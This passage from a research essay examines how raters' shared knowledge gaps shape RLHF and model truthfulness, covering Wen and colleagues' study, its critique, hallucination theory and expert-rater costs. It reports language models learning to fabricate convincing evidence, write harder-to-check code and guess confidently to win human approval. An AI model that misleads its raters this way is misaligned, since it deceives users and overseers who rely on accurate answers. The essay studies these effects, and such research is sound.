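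The method also has two limits that Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge. It assigns each rater one fixed value for all questions in a task, so it can't represent a rater who knows history well but nothing about medicine. It also works poorly when raters have only two options, such as answer A and answer B. On a two-option test, it estimated the expertise of a 90% accurate rater at only 0.28. The method doesn't help much when raters are equally good overall, either. On a set of Reddit comments labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM's results were within half a point of those from ordinary training.

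Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, bring out a more basic obstacle. They work on simulated robots, with raters who compare two movements instead of two answers, but they start from the same Bradley-Terry model. Their version gives each rater k a trust value α_k, so that

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_k (r_A − r_B))).

A positive α means the rater's choices follow the reward, and a value near zero means they are unrelated to it. A negative α means the rater reliably prefers the worse option, so the developer can make those votes useful by reversing them.

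Changing the sign of every α and every r leaves all the predicted choices the same, because the two changes cancel. The votes therefore fit exactly as well whether eight raters are right and two are consistently wrong, or the two are right and the eight are consistently wrong. More votes from the same people cannot distinguish these cases.

Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that reliable raters outnumber misleading ones. They start training with a reward of zero everywhere and give all raters equal weight, so the larger group determines the direction the reward takes. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, their method found the correct direction about 99% of the time. When most raters share a gap in their knowledge, the larger group is wrong, and the same procedure would treat the raters who know the fact as misleading. Real raters are rarely wrong about everything.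 A pool that shares a misconception about one treaty may still be right about most of history, and then the reward model will learn the right direction overall but keep that one error.

### Using more than the votes

Deciding between an informed minority and a mistaken majority requires information beyond the ratings themselves. One possible source is a judgement about which questions raters can answer. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's choice is likely to match what the rater truly values, given gaps in knowledge and other weaknesses. They tested this where feedback was likely to be unreliable, and report that the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than models fitted in the usual way did.

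Putting more weight on comparisons that raters understand, such as one about the capital of France, could help because people generally prefer true answers when they can recognise them. The reward model would then have a better chance of learning that accuracy counts for more than a confident tone. It might then prefer 1494 in the treaty question even though most raters chose 1498, but for that it would need some knowledge of the date as well as a preference for accuracy. Someone also has to estimate which comparisons the raters understand, and that estimate is likely to miss a gap in knowledge that the raters share and nobody suspects.

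Another approach asks raters to answer a question and predict how others will answer it. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) use these predictions to select the answer that turns out more popular than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular". The method relies on the fact that people who know a common answer is wrong often know that it is common, while people who believe that answer tend to expect others to agree with them.

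In a hypothetical group of 100 raters answering the treaty question, 56 choose 1498 and 44 choose 1494. Twenty of the 44 know the date and realise that 1498 is a common mistake, so they predict that 70% will choose 1498. The 56 who chose 1498 also predict 70%, and the 24 who guessed 1494 predict 60%. The average prediction for 1498 is 67.6%, but only 56% chose it. For 1494, the average prediction is 32.4% and the actual share is 44%, so 1494 is surprisingly popular and wins.

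The rule can therefore recover a fact that only a minority knows, and it needs no record of how the raters did on earlier questions. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested it on topics including American state capitals and the diagnosis of skin lesions, and it made fewer errors than majority voting.

Whether the rule works depends on what the raters expect of each other, though. If the eighty people who don't know the date think the question is obscure and predict an even split, while the twenty who know still predict 70%, the average prediction for 1498 drops to 54%. The actual 56% is now higher than predicted, so the rule selects the wrong date. This risk seems greater with falsehoods that a language model has made up, because an expert can often foresee a famous misconception but may have no idea how many people would believe an invented detail that nobody has met before. And if none of the raters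 knows the fact, neither their answers nor their predictions contain any information about it.

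## Whether training on such ratings makes models less truthful

Raters who share a gap in knowledge can make the same mistake in thousands of comparisons without making the finished model less truthful. Most comparisons don't depend on a fact that raters lack, and a model that learns to be accurate where raters can spot errors may stay accurate where they can't. But training could also do more damage than the ratings alone would suggest, because the model may happen to produce the kinds of error that raters miss and learn to produce them more often.

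Some researchers think training on these ratings is a serious source of falsehoods in language models. Others think most of the falsehoods exist before raters see any answers, and that other parts of training preserve them.

### Training for a rater in a hurry

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of the first view. They asked people to judge answers from language models before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had written each answer. Some answers were to reading questions from the QuALITY dataset. The model chose between the right answer and the most popular wrong one and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to judge it with the passage beside them. The other answers were programs written to solve coding challenges from the APPS collection. Raters had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. A program counted as correct if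 it passed all the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

The raters were probably better than average. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading questions, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had dropped recruits who did badly in a trial round, including those who agreed blindly with the model's arguments, and paid more for correct judgments.

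For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained to reproduce people's verdicts on arguments for answers to such questions. The other was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they used the stand-in that approved anything passing the two simplest tests. In all three set-ups, training barely changed the language models' accuracy, but raters approved more of their answers and misjudged more of them.

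| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare two wrong answers to the same question. After the task-specific training, raters did worse than chance on these two-choice questions.

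Raters tried at least as hard with the trained models. On the reading questions they used the full three minutes for both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the set-up, so the decline in their accuracy wasn't due to a few gullible people.

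Wen and colleagues read through the answers and found that both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. The untrained version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. When asked about moving funds to open-access journals, the trained version supported the wrong answer with quotations full of invented economic statistics, and the rater noted that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. The untrained version might start by defending answer A and end by defending B, which made the error easier to spot, whereas the trained version argued consistently for a falsehood or made a small error about cause and effect that was harder to notice.

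The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%. Both programs were wrong, but the trained model's passed every test the rater wrote, while the untrained model's failed straight away.

The experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge gaps than these numbers suggest. The raters had a passage containing the answer to each reading question, so they were short of time rather than knowledge. A rater who can't find the relevant line in three minutes may be in much the same position as one who never had it, but more time would help only the first. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

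Hosking and colleagues found that raters overlooked more errors in assertive answers. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They offer this only as preliminary evidence of RLHF's effect, since a single model can differ from the others in many other ways.

### What the reward model could not see

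In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on Wen's experiment but came to doubt it. When they repeated the training on the reading questions, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

The published code suggested why. It cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the language model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage. So the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer, the reward model couldn't have recognised it, and training could only improve how convincing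 the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in what the model learned, but the original decline in accuracy also depended on using the older model or on having it answer without reasoning first.

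They complain that Wen's paper doesn't mention these restrictions. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But the appendix also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model was given part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out the real set-up.

A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They wrote that popular training software commonly shortens texts, although the largest laboratories probably have the resources to avoid it. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. That situation is reasonable to study, but withholding the passage is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its methods as standard practice.

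The critique is strong on the reading task but leaves much open elsewhere. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also retrained only one of the three set-ups. The code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect there. They don't dispute that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

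The flaw is still relevant to knowledge gaps, because a reward model that has never seen the passage resembles a pool of raters who all lack the fact. In Wen's version, the language model mostly lacked it too, and training made its answers more persuasive. Training made answers more accurate in the corrected version, where both models had the fact. Neither experiment covers the treaty question, where the language model may well have learned the date, 1494, from its training data while the raters don't know it. The model could then give the true answer, but the ratings would do little to reward it for doing so.

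### Errors that exist before the first rating

The second view starts from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if the training text contained none.

They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A tester draws statements, half from the training text and half at random from E, and uses the language model to sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Call the share it sorts wrongly err_iiv (for "is it valid"), and the probability that the model writes an error err. Then

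err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text.

In the proof, 2 × err_iiv equals the share of errors above the threshold plus the share of the training text below it, because the test is half valid text and half errors. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model produces these errors at least as often as their share of E. A calibrated model also puts about as much probability below the threshold as the training text does. There are |V| valid statements, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for only a little of this probability, at most |V|/|E|, and errors account for the rest.

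A badly calibrated model could avoid the bound, but pretraining tends to shrink the calibration error δ. If δ isn't zero, the model can fit its training text better by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

Birthdays illustrate the bound. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so |V|/|E| is tiny. No pattern connects names with dates, so a model that has never read someone's birthday can't tell the true date from false ones much better than chance. Its err_iiv is therefore close to one half, and the bound on err is close to 100%.

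When a collection mixes common and rare facts, as most do, Kalai and colleagues estimate a model's minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. They follow Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear only once, then roughly 20% of further draws will be facts that never appeared in it. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the amount of data grows. In this example, with perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for a hundred million training examples and about 8% for a million.

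This theory explains some falsehoods much better than others. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once. The theory therefore explains an invented date for a minor local treaty better than it explains misdating the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1498, since the correct date appears in a great many texts. Popular misconceptions have a different source, because models can copy them from the training text, and Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces some of them.

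### Tests that reward guessing

The bound applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", which is never false, and so remove errors without adding knowledge. Kalai and colleagues think this happens too little because developers tune their models to do well on tests that penalize that answer.

Most such tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model's best guess has any chance of being right, guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

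They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. Suppose a model is 60% sure that the treaty dates from 1494. With t = 0.5 a mistake costs one point, and answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. With t = 0.75 a mistake costs three points (the paper has two, which doesn't match its own formula), answering is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the model does better to abstain.

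Even a grader who knew every fact would encourage guessing under the usual scoring rule. Raters may follow a similar rule without being told to, since refusals lowered quality scores more than any other fault in Hosking's study. But Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how many falsehoods the scoring rule adds to a trained model's answers.

### When the teacher knows more than the model

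John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described another source of falsehood in a 2023 talk. Before RLHF, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers written by people. Schulman gave the example, reported by The Decoder, of an answer that correctly names *Solo* as the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model has learned nothing about the film, imitating that answer teaches it to give a title even when the title is a guess. An example that declines to answer can also teach a model to withhold something it has learned.

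Unlike a rater with a knowledge gap, the person who writes a training example knows more than the model, and can't tell which facts the model has already learned. More expert writers could make this mismatch worse by supplying more facts that are new to the model.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) explained why Schulman saw reinforcement learning as part of the solution. RLHF scores answers that the model wrote itself, so a model that makes things up will mostly be wrong and score badly. It should therefore learn to answer from what it knows or to abstain. One reader objected that training which adjusts the whole network might simply teach the model the new fact, along with the habit of answering. That could well happen for *Solo*, but Goldberg worries about what the model will do when asked about the next film it hasn't heard of.

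RLHF discourages invented answers only if raters give them low scores. Schulman conceded that raters sometimes lack the information to verify a statement, and that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". His defence of RLHF therefore depends on raters spotting invented answers, which a shared gap in knowledge prevents.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested part of this argument by training Llama 2 7B to write short biographies. Some of the training texts came from the model itself. Others came from the same model with access to a search system, and these were more accurate but contained many facts the model might not know. An automatic measure, FActScore, estimated the percentage of correct facts in the biographies each version wrote without search.

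| Version of the model | Correct facts | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| Imitated its own texts | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| Imitated the more accurate, searched texts | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| Learned to prefer its own more accurate texts | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| Learned to prefer searched texts to its own | 23.5% | 34.9 |

Imitating better texts made the model slightly worse, as Schulman had predicted, though a difference of 2.2 points on a test of 183 biographies is weak evidence. The result in the last row is far more striking. For it, Lin and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. The preferred texts were more accurate on the whole, but training the model to prefer them still added about eleven errors to each biography. The model seems to have learned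 to give specific details without gaining the knowledge behind them.

Lin and colleagues also studied general training on a larger model and found that the usual rewards favoured longer, more detailed answers, which contained more false claims. The model scored its own answers at this stage, so no human raters were involved. A preference for detail can therefore increase false claims even when no human rater has missed any, although raters who prefer detail would presumably have the same effect.

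### If raters never missed a falsehood

If training mainly exploits what raters miss, perfect ratings should remove most of the falsehoods, or at least stop wrong answers from becoming more convincing. If the falsehoods come mainly from pretraining and the reward for guessing, many should remain even with perfect ratings.

A small extension of Kalai's scoring example shows how the two causes combine. Suppose raters approve every true answer and a share f of false ones, and each approved answer earns one point. A guess with probability p of being true then earns p + (1 − p)f on average. If the model has a one in ten chance of being right, guessing earns it 0.1 points with perfect raters (f = 0). It earns 0.685 with raters who approve 65% of wrong answers, roughly the rate in Wen's reading task after task-specific training. Both scores are higher than the zero the model gets for "I don't know",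 so it still gains by guessing when raters are perfect, but much less.

The confidence threshold would stop guessing if raters were perfect. But if the share of falsehoods they miss, f, is greater than the threshold, t, then even an answer that is certain to be false has a positive expected score, f − (1 − f) × t/(1 − t). With t = 0.5 and raters who miss 65% of falsehoods, a plausible false answer earns 0.3 points on average. Kalai's remedy for guessing therefore depends on graders recognising wrong answers, which is mostly the case on benchmarks with answer keys but often not with human raters.

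Wen and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They repeated the training with the gold label as the reward, so only correct answers were rewarded. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. On the reading questions, raters often chose "unsure" because the reward had not made the arguments persuasive. On the programs, raters became better calibrated. These results support the first view, but the reading task had the same weakness as in the main experiment, because the language model apparently saw only a fragment of each passage.

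The FLAME results support both views. When the model learned from accurate preferences between its own texts, its share of correct facts rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. Well over half of the facts were still wrong, presumably because the model didn't know enough to write a correct biography. When the preferred texts contained facts from outside the model, training on accurate preferences did serious harm. So correct ratings aren't enough, and it also matters whether the model could have written the preferred answer from its own knowledge. In standard RLHF the model usually writes both answers, so the harmful case is less typical.

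Results from training on real human preferences are mixed. Chandna and colleagues raised accuracy by 23 points with a reward model trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such votes generally teach models to deceive. But their reward model could read a passage that contained the answer. Older evidence is less favourable. A commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed out that in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models trained with RLHF made things up more often than models that had only imitated example answers. Another commenter checked the results by model size and replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin.

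Kalai and colleagues also reprint two charts on confidence from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that the model gave to answers on a multiple-choice test matched how often those answers were right. Afterwards the match was clearly worse. This doesn't show whether ratings or tests were responsible, because raters who like assertive answers and tests that reward guessing would both push a model towards overconfidence. A model can also lose calibration without becoming less accurate.

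*Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, an essay from the same debate, takes a position between the two. It predicts that training on human judgements will make models a good deal more truthful in the short term, but notes that the approach was already showing signs of failure with WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web and cited sources. The prediction seems about right for facts that raters know or can easily look up. For facts that most raters don't know, the evidence that training makes models less truthful comes mainly from small models in set-ups that made this result more likely.

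The system cards that developers publish with new models don't settle whether preference training makes models less truthful, because they mostly compare finished models, which also differ in size, training text and access to search. A better test would measure the same model's accuracy just before and just after preference training, separately for facts that raters know and facts they don't. If the first view is right, accuracy should improve on the known facts and stay flat or fall on the others, even where the model answered correctly before preference training.

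## The case for expert raters and more time

Raters in one pool may all lack knowledge that people in another pool have, such as when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, so a developer can often close the gap by hiring different people. On this view, plausible falsehoods get through because developers buy cheap judgements. The remedy is to match each question to people who know the field, let them skip what they don't know, and pay them for the time that checking takes.

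The treaty example supports this. When 20% of raters know the date and 70% of the others prefer the wrong one, 1498, a majority of five raters picks that date 61% of the time. If those raters earn $15 an hour, five of them cost as much as one historian at $75 an hour. If 80% of such historians know the date and the rest are as easily misled as the raters who don't, a single historian picks the wrong date 14% of the time.

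A developer would need specialists for only some questions, since almost anyone can judge a packing list. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on preference data for reward models, mentions questions whose answers people outside the field can't easily rank. A skip button would help find these, because a question that many raters skip probably needs a specialist. But like an "unsure" option, it would miss questions on which raters share a misconception.

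### Skipping, time limits and pay

Developers haven't always moved in this direction. People who rated answers from Google's chatbot Gemini for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could once skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing internal guidance viewed by TechCrunch, reports that Google had the firm end this in December 2024. The new guidance read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that "the point of skipping was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

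Google replied that raters also assess style and format. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but together help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters judge only what they understand.

The reply makes it less likely that these ratings trained a reward model directly. They could still affect models indirectly, because a company that measures its models by ratings has a reason to keep the version that raters like better. If raters judge only the familiar parts, one who knows no pharmacology can still fairly assess the layout of an answer about two medicines. But if the rater must also give an overall score, that score won't measure whether the medicines are safe together, and anyone who later uses the data may take it as approval of the whole answer. The rater's note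 solves this only if someone uses it to give the score less weight.

Time is often short as well. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 Communications Workers of America report produced by the union's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. Among workers who receive an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The median wage was $15 an hour.

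Two thirds of the workers also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. So at least some of them had time to check facts but were not paid to do so. The union has an interest in these findings, the sample is small, and data work includes much besides rating chatbots. Still, the complaints fit the view that missed errors are partly a matter of cost. They also suggest that the same workers often lack both time and training, so it is hard to tell which causes a given mistake.

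### The market for expertise

Some developers now pay much more. The recruiting firm Mercor supplies contractors for OpenAI's projects and told Cox that it hires experts "for their expertise and judgement". Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT* reports that Mercor organises the work on Project Lily through another recruiter, Crossing Hurdles, and that the work pays over $50 an hour, well above the average for similar moderation work.

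Specialists can cost far more than that. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that judge answers about images, offered experts $250 an hour through the firm Surge AI. Its developers needed experts in mathematics and in each of 30 academic subjects, and even at that rate they describe finding suitable people as a key challenge.

Other researchers have paid people they call experts much less, partly because they define the word differently. An expert can be someone with a bachelor's degree in the subject or someone who has published research on the exact question. A price or an accuracy figure for "expert raters" means little unless we know which kind of expert was hired.

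People who already use chatbots at work may be a cheaper source of expertise. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that users know their own fields much better than hired raters do, although a company can monitor hired raters' effort more easily. To gauge how much care users take, the paper proposes showing them one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users may choose each about equally often.

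This could work well for a programmer who runs the code in both answers, but less well for someone who asks about the treaty because they don't know the date. The test of attention can also mislead, because a user who correctly rejects the stronger model's answer for containing a plausible falsehood will look inattentive on that comparison.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Paying raters for their judgement doesn't ensure that they use it. In September 2026 Cox reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI in their ratings. One of them said people do this "all the time" and that "tons" in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor's contracts forbid it, and the firm said it immediately removes any expert it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

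Ratings become less independent when raters consult chatbots. If three of five raters ask the same chatbot and follow its advice, that advice determines every majority vote, whatever the other two raters know. Because the three agree with each other, they also look more reliable than the other two. If they consult the model that wrote the answers, or one trained on similar text, that model may repeat the misconception and label the answer correct. That label would then appear in the data as a human judgement, perhaps even an expert one.

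Raters' use of AI is difficult to detect. Under internal guidance, contractors who review other people's work must not use AI-detection software, which is considered unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look instead for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. These signs reveal copied explanations better than copied verdicts. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is right and then explains the choice in her own words leaves little trace. A historian who recognises 1494 at once may also work fast enough to be suspected of using AI.

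Nobody outside these companies knows how many ratings this affects. The contractor who showed Cox an apparent termination letter said they "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work. For that person, at least, the problem seems to have been motivation, which hiring better-qualified people wouldn't necessarily fix.

### What experts notice in long answers

Most of the direct evidence for using expert raters comes from studies of answers several paragraphs long. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, including biology, law and history. These experts read pairs of answers to questions from Reddit, chose the better answer in each pair and wrote a paragraph explaining why. Some pairs contained one answer from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model,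 and one popular human answer.

The researchers analysed 50 of these explanations alongside 50 that non-expert raters had written in OpenAI's earlier WebGPT project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of theirs, and non-experts in 20. Completeness, or whether an answer covered everything it should, was decisive in 12 of the expert explanations and 6 of the non-expert ones. Non-experts were far more likely to base their choice on brevity or on specific details. The haggling envoys in the wrong answer about the treaty are this kind of detail.

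One expert noticed an answer's false claim that blood thinners break up clots. The claim is plausible because the drugs' name suggests it and they do affect clotting.

The comparison is imperfect because the two groups judged different questions and different models' answers. The experts also had to explain their choices, while WebGPT's raters didn't, and the experts wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention facts. But both groups cited ease of understanding equally often, so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A larger limitation is that raters can mention accuracy and still misjudge it, and Xu and colleagues did not test their experts on answers with hidden errors.

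In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) asked people with degrees in the relevant fields to choose between a human answer and a GPT-4 answer to each of 698 questions. These experts also highlighted each faulty passage in both answers and explained what was wrong. They complained most often about missing information and unhelpful references, including web links that GPT-4 had invented. The human and GPT-4 answers both scored well on factual accuracy.

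The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 80.7% of the time. Its answers may have been better, since they also scored higher overall on the individual criteria. Sachdeva and colleagues think GPT-4's persuasive style also played a part, but without an answer key their data can't show how much. A high accuracy score could mean that an answer contained few false statements or that the experts missed some.

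Experts also often disagree. Sachdeva and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.59 in law to 0.01 in physics, though the physics figure comes from only about 14 questions. Some of this disagreement is about taste. Xu and colleagues found that experts weighted qualities such as completeness and clarity differently, so two people who knew the same facts could still prefer different answers.

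Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, met the same difficulty with longer texts. They hired four people with doctorates and one with a master's degree to rank reports that AI systems had written from searches of the scientific literature. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, and the experts agreed with each other 55% of the time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are good enough for comparing whole systems, but they recommend asking experts directly about a particular quality, such as whether the citations support the claims. They also found that the depth of a person's expertise affected the result.

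A developer who hires a pharmacologist but asks only which answer she prefers may waste much of her expertise. She might notice a wrong dose in one answer but still choose it because it explains the drug more clearly. Asking her separately whether the facts are right would let her report the error. Training can also supply some of the missing skill. The non-specialist raters in Jain's study at Google DeepMind improved with practice.

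### Specialists tested in their own fields

The most demanding test of expert raters so far suggests that knowing a field is not enough to catch false statements about it. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited doctoral students who had published in the areas they would judge, from control theory to public health. Each student wrote six research questions, which AI systems answered with long reports. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. For about 40 claims from each report, they decided whether the scientific literature supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open.

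The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 in the test. They made 120 of these by altering real sentences from the reports, and confirmed by hand that each change had introduced an error. One alteration swapped two papers, crediting each with the other's finding about antibiotic resistance in soil. Another changed the frequency of a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. A third changed "among the factors" behind language students' listening scores to the "primary factor". These changes imitated mistakes the researchers had seen AI systems make in a pilot study.

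The other 23 hidden claims were true. The researchers picked narrow statements with a citation, had a language model check that the cited source supported each one, and then checked again themselves. When the researchers later revealed all the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, the specialists accepted 99.3% of the intended answers.

On their own, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because most were false. The specialists got about 56 of the 143 claims wrong. At most 23 of those mistakes can have been rejections of true claims, so at least 33 were approvals of false ones. If the score counts only whether a claim has support, their false positive rate was between 28% and 47%.

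The unusual mix also makes 60.8% a poor estimate of how accurate specialists are on an ordinary report. Without the altered claims, 27% of claims are unsupported according to the final labels. On a report with that share, someone who accepted every true claim would be right about 87% of the time even if they also accepted 47% of the false ones.

Lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the errors. The specialists knew that the task contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They also reported high confidence in their answers. Huang and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the difficulty of the work. In their pilot study, a hard claim could take hours to check because the evidence was scattered across technical papers, and people's attention declined as they worked through a report.

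Expertise was also narrow. People who studied how to train language models by reinforcement learning were often slower and less accurate when checking a report about search-based models, although both subjects belong to the same small field. A second opinion helped less than the researchers expected, because a second judge whose expertise was slightly outside the subject tended to defer to the first. In the main study, each specialist chose their own questions, which should have reduced this problem.

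The experiment didn't measure how much each cause contributed, but the altered sentences give a clue. Someone who knows the field may find "primary factor" suspicious, but few people remember which of two papers made a minor point about soil bacteria, so even a specialist has to open the papers to catch that swap. The test therefore measured whether people checked carefully more than what they already knew.

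### Returning to disputed claims

Huang and colleagues then had the specialists review their own labels in three rounds. In each round, an AI system checked the claims and gave a verdict with evidence. When the verdict differed from the current label, the specialist compared the arguments for each and changed the label only if the AI system's was better. The researchers used a stronger AI system each time and told the specialists that both the system and their own earlier judgements could be wrong.

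| Stage | Claims that needed expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First review | 361 | 21.1% | about 80% |
| Second review | 247 | 7.7% | about 86% |
| Third review | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The reviews took about half as long as the first pass and removed roughly three quarters of the errors on the hidden claims. The specialists didn't simply accept what the AI system told them. In the first review, they had been right and the system wrong on about 16% of the hidden claims. They kept the correct verdict on most of these but gave it up on 2.8% of all the hidden claims.

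On another 11.2%, both the specialist and the system were wrong, and the specialists corrected none of these errors. This is expected, because the procedure gives nobody a reason to recheck a claim on which the specialist and the system agree. Stronger systems in the later rounds could raise new objections, but an error that every system shared with the specialist would remain.

The study also had no group that reviewed its work without an AI system, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewing the work a second time. Fifteen test reports at three per specialist implies only five specialists, although the improvement in the last round held up when the researchers allowed for differences between reports.

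Other collections of expert labels may contain similar mistakes. ExpertQA, for example, consists of AI answers that specialists have marked for accuracy. Huang and colleagues took 30 claims on which their own system disagreed with these labels and asked experts to judge them without seeing either verdict. The experts agreed with the system on 28. They were allowed to use AI tools, which may have pushed them towards the system's conclusions, but the result is still a reason not to treat one expert's verdict as the truth.

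### The cost of checking one long answer

Huang and colleagues needed over 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including reviews. If the first pass took 65.5% of that time throughout, it came to about 17 minutes per claim. At that rate, a first pass through a chatbot's research report with 100 factual claims would take about 28 hours. Hwang's experts, who only ranked reports, spent about 16 minutes on each whole report.

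The table compares these speeds at two rates of pay. Huang and colleagues paid about $30 an hour, and Multimodal RewardBench paid $250.

| What the expert does with the report | Time | Cost at $30 an hour | Cost at $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it and ranks it against others | 16 minutes | $8 | $66 |
| Checks every claim once | 28 hours | $830 | $6,900 |
| Checks every claim and does three reviews | 42 hours | $1,270 | $10,600 |

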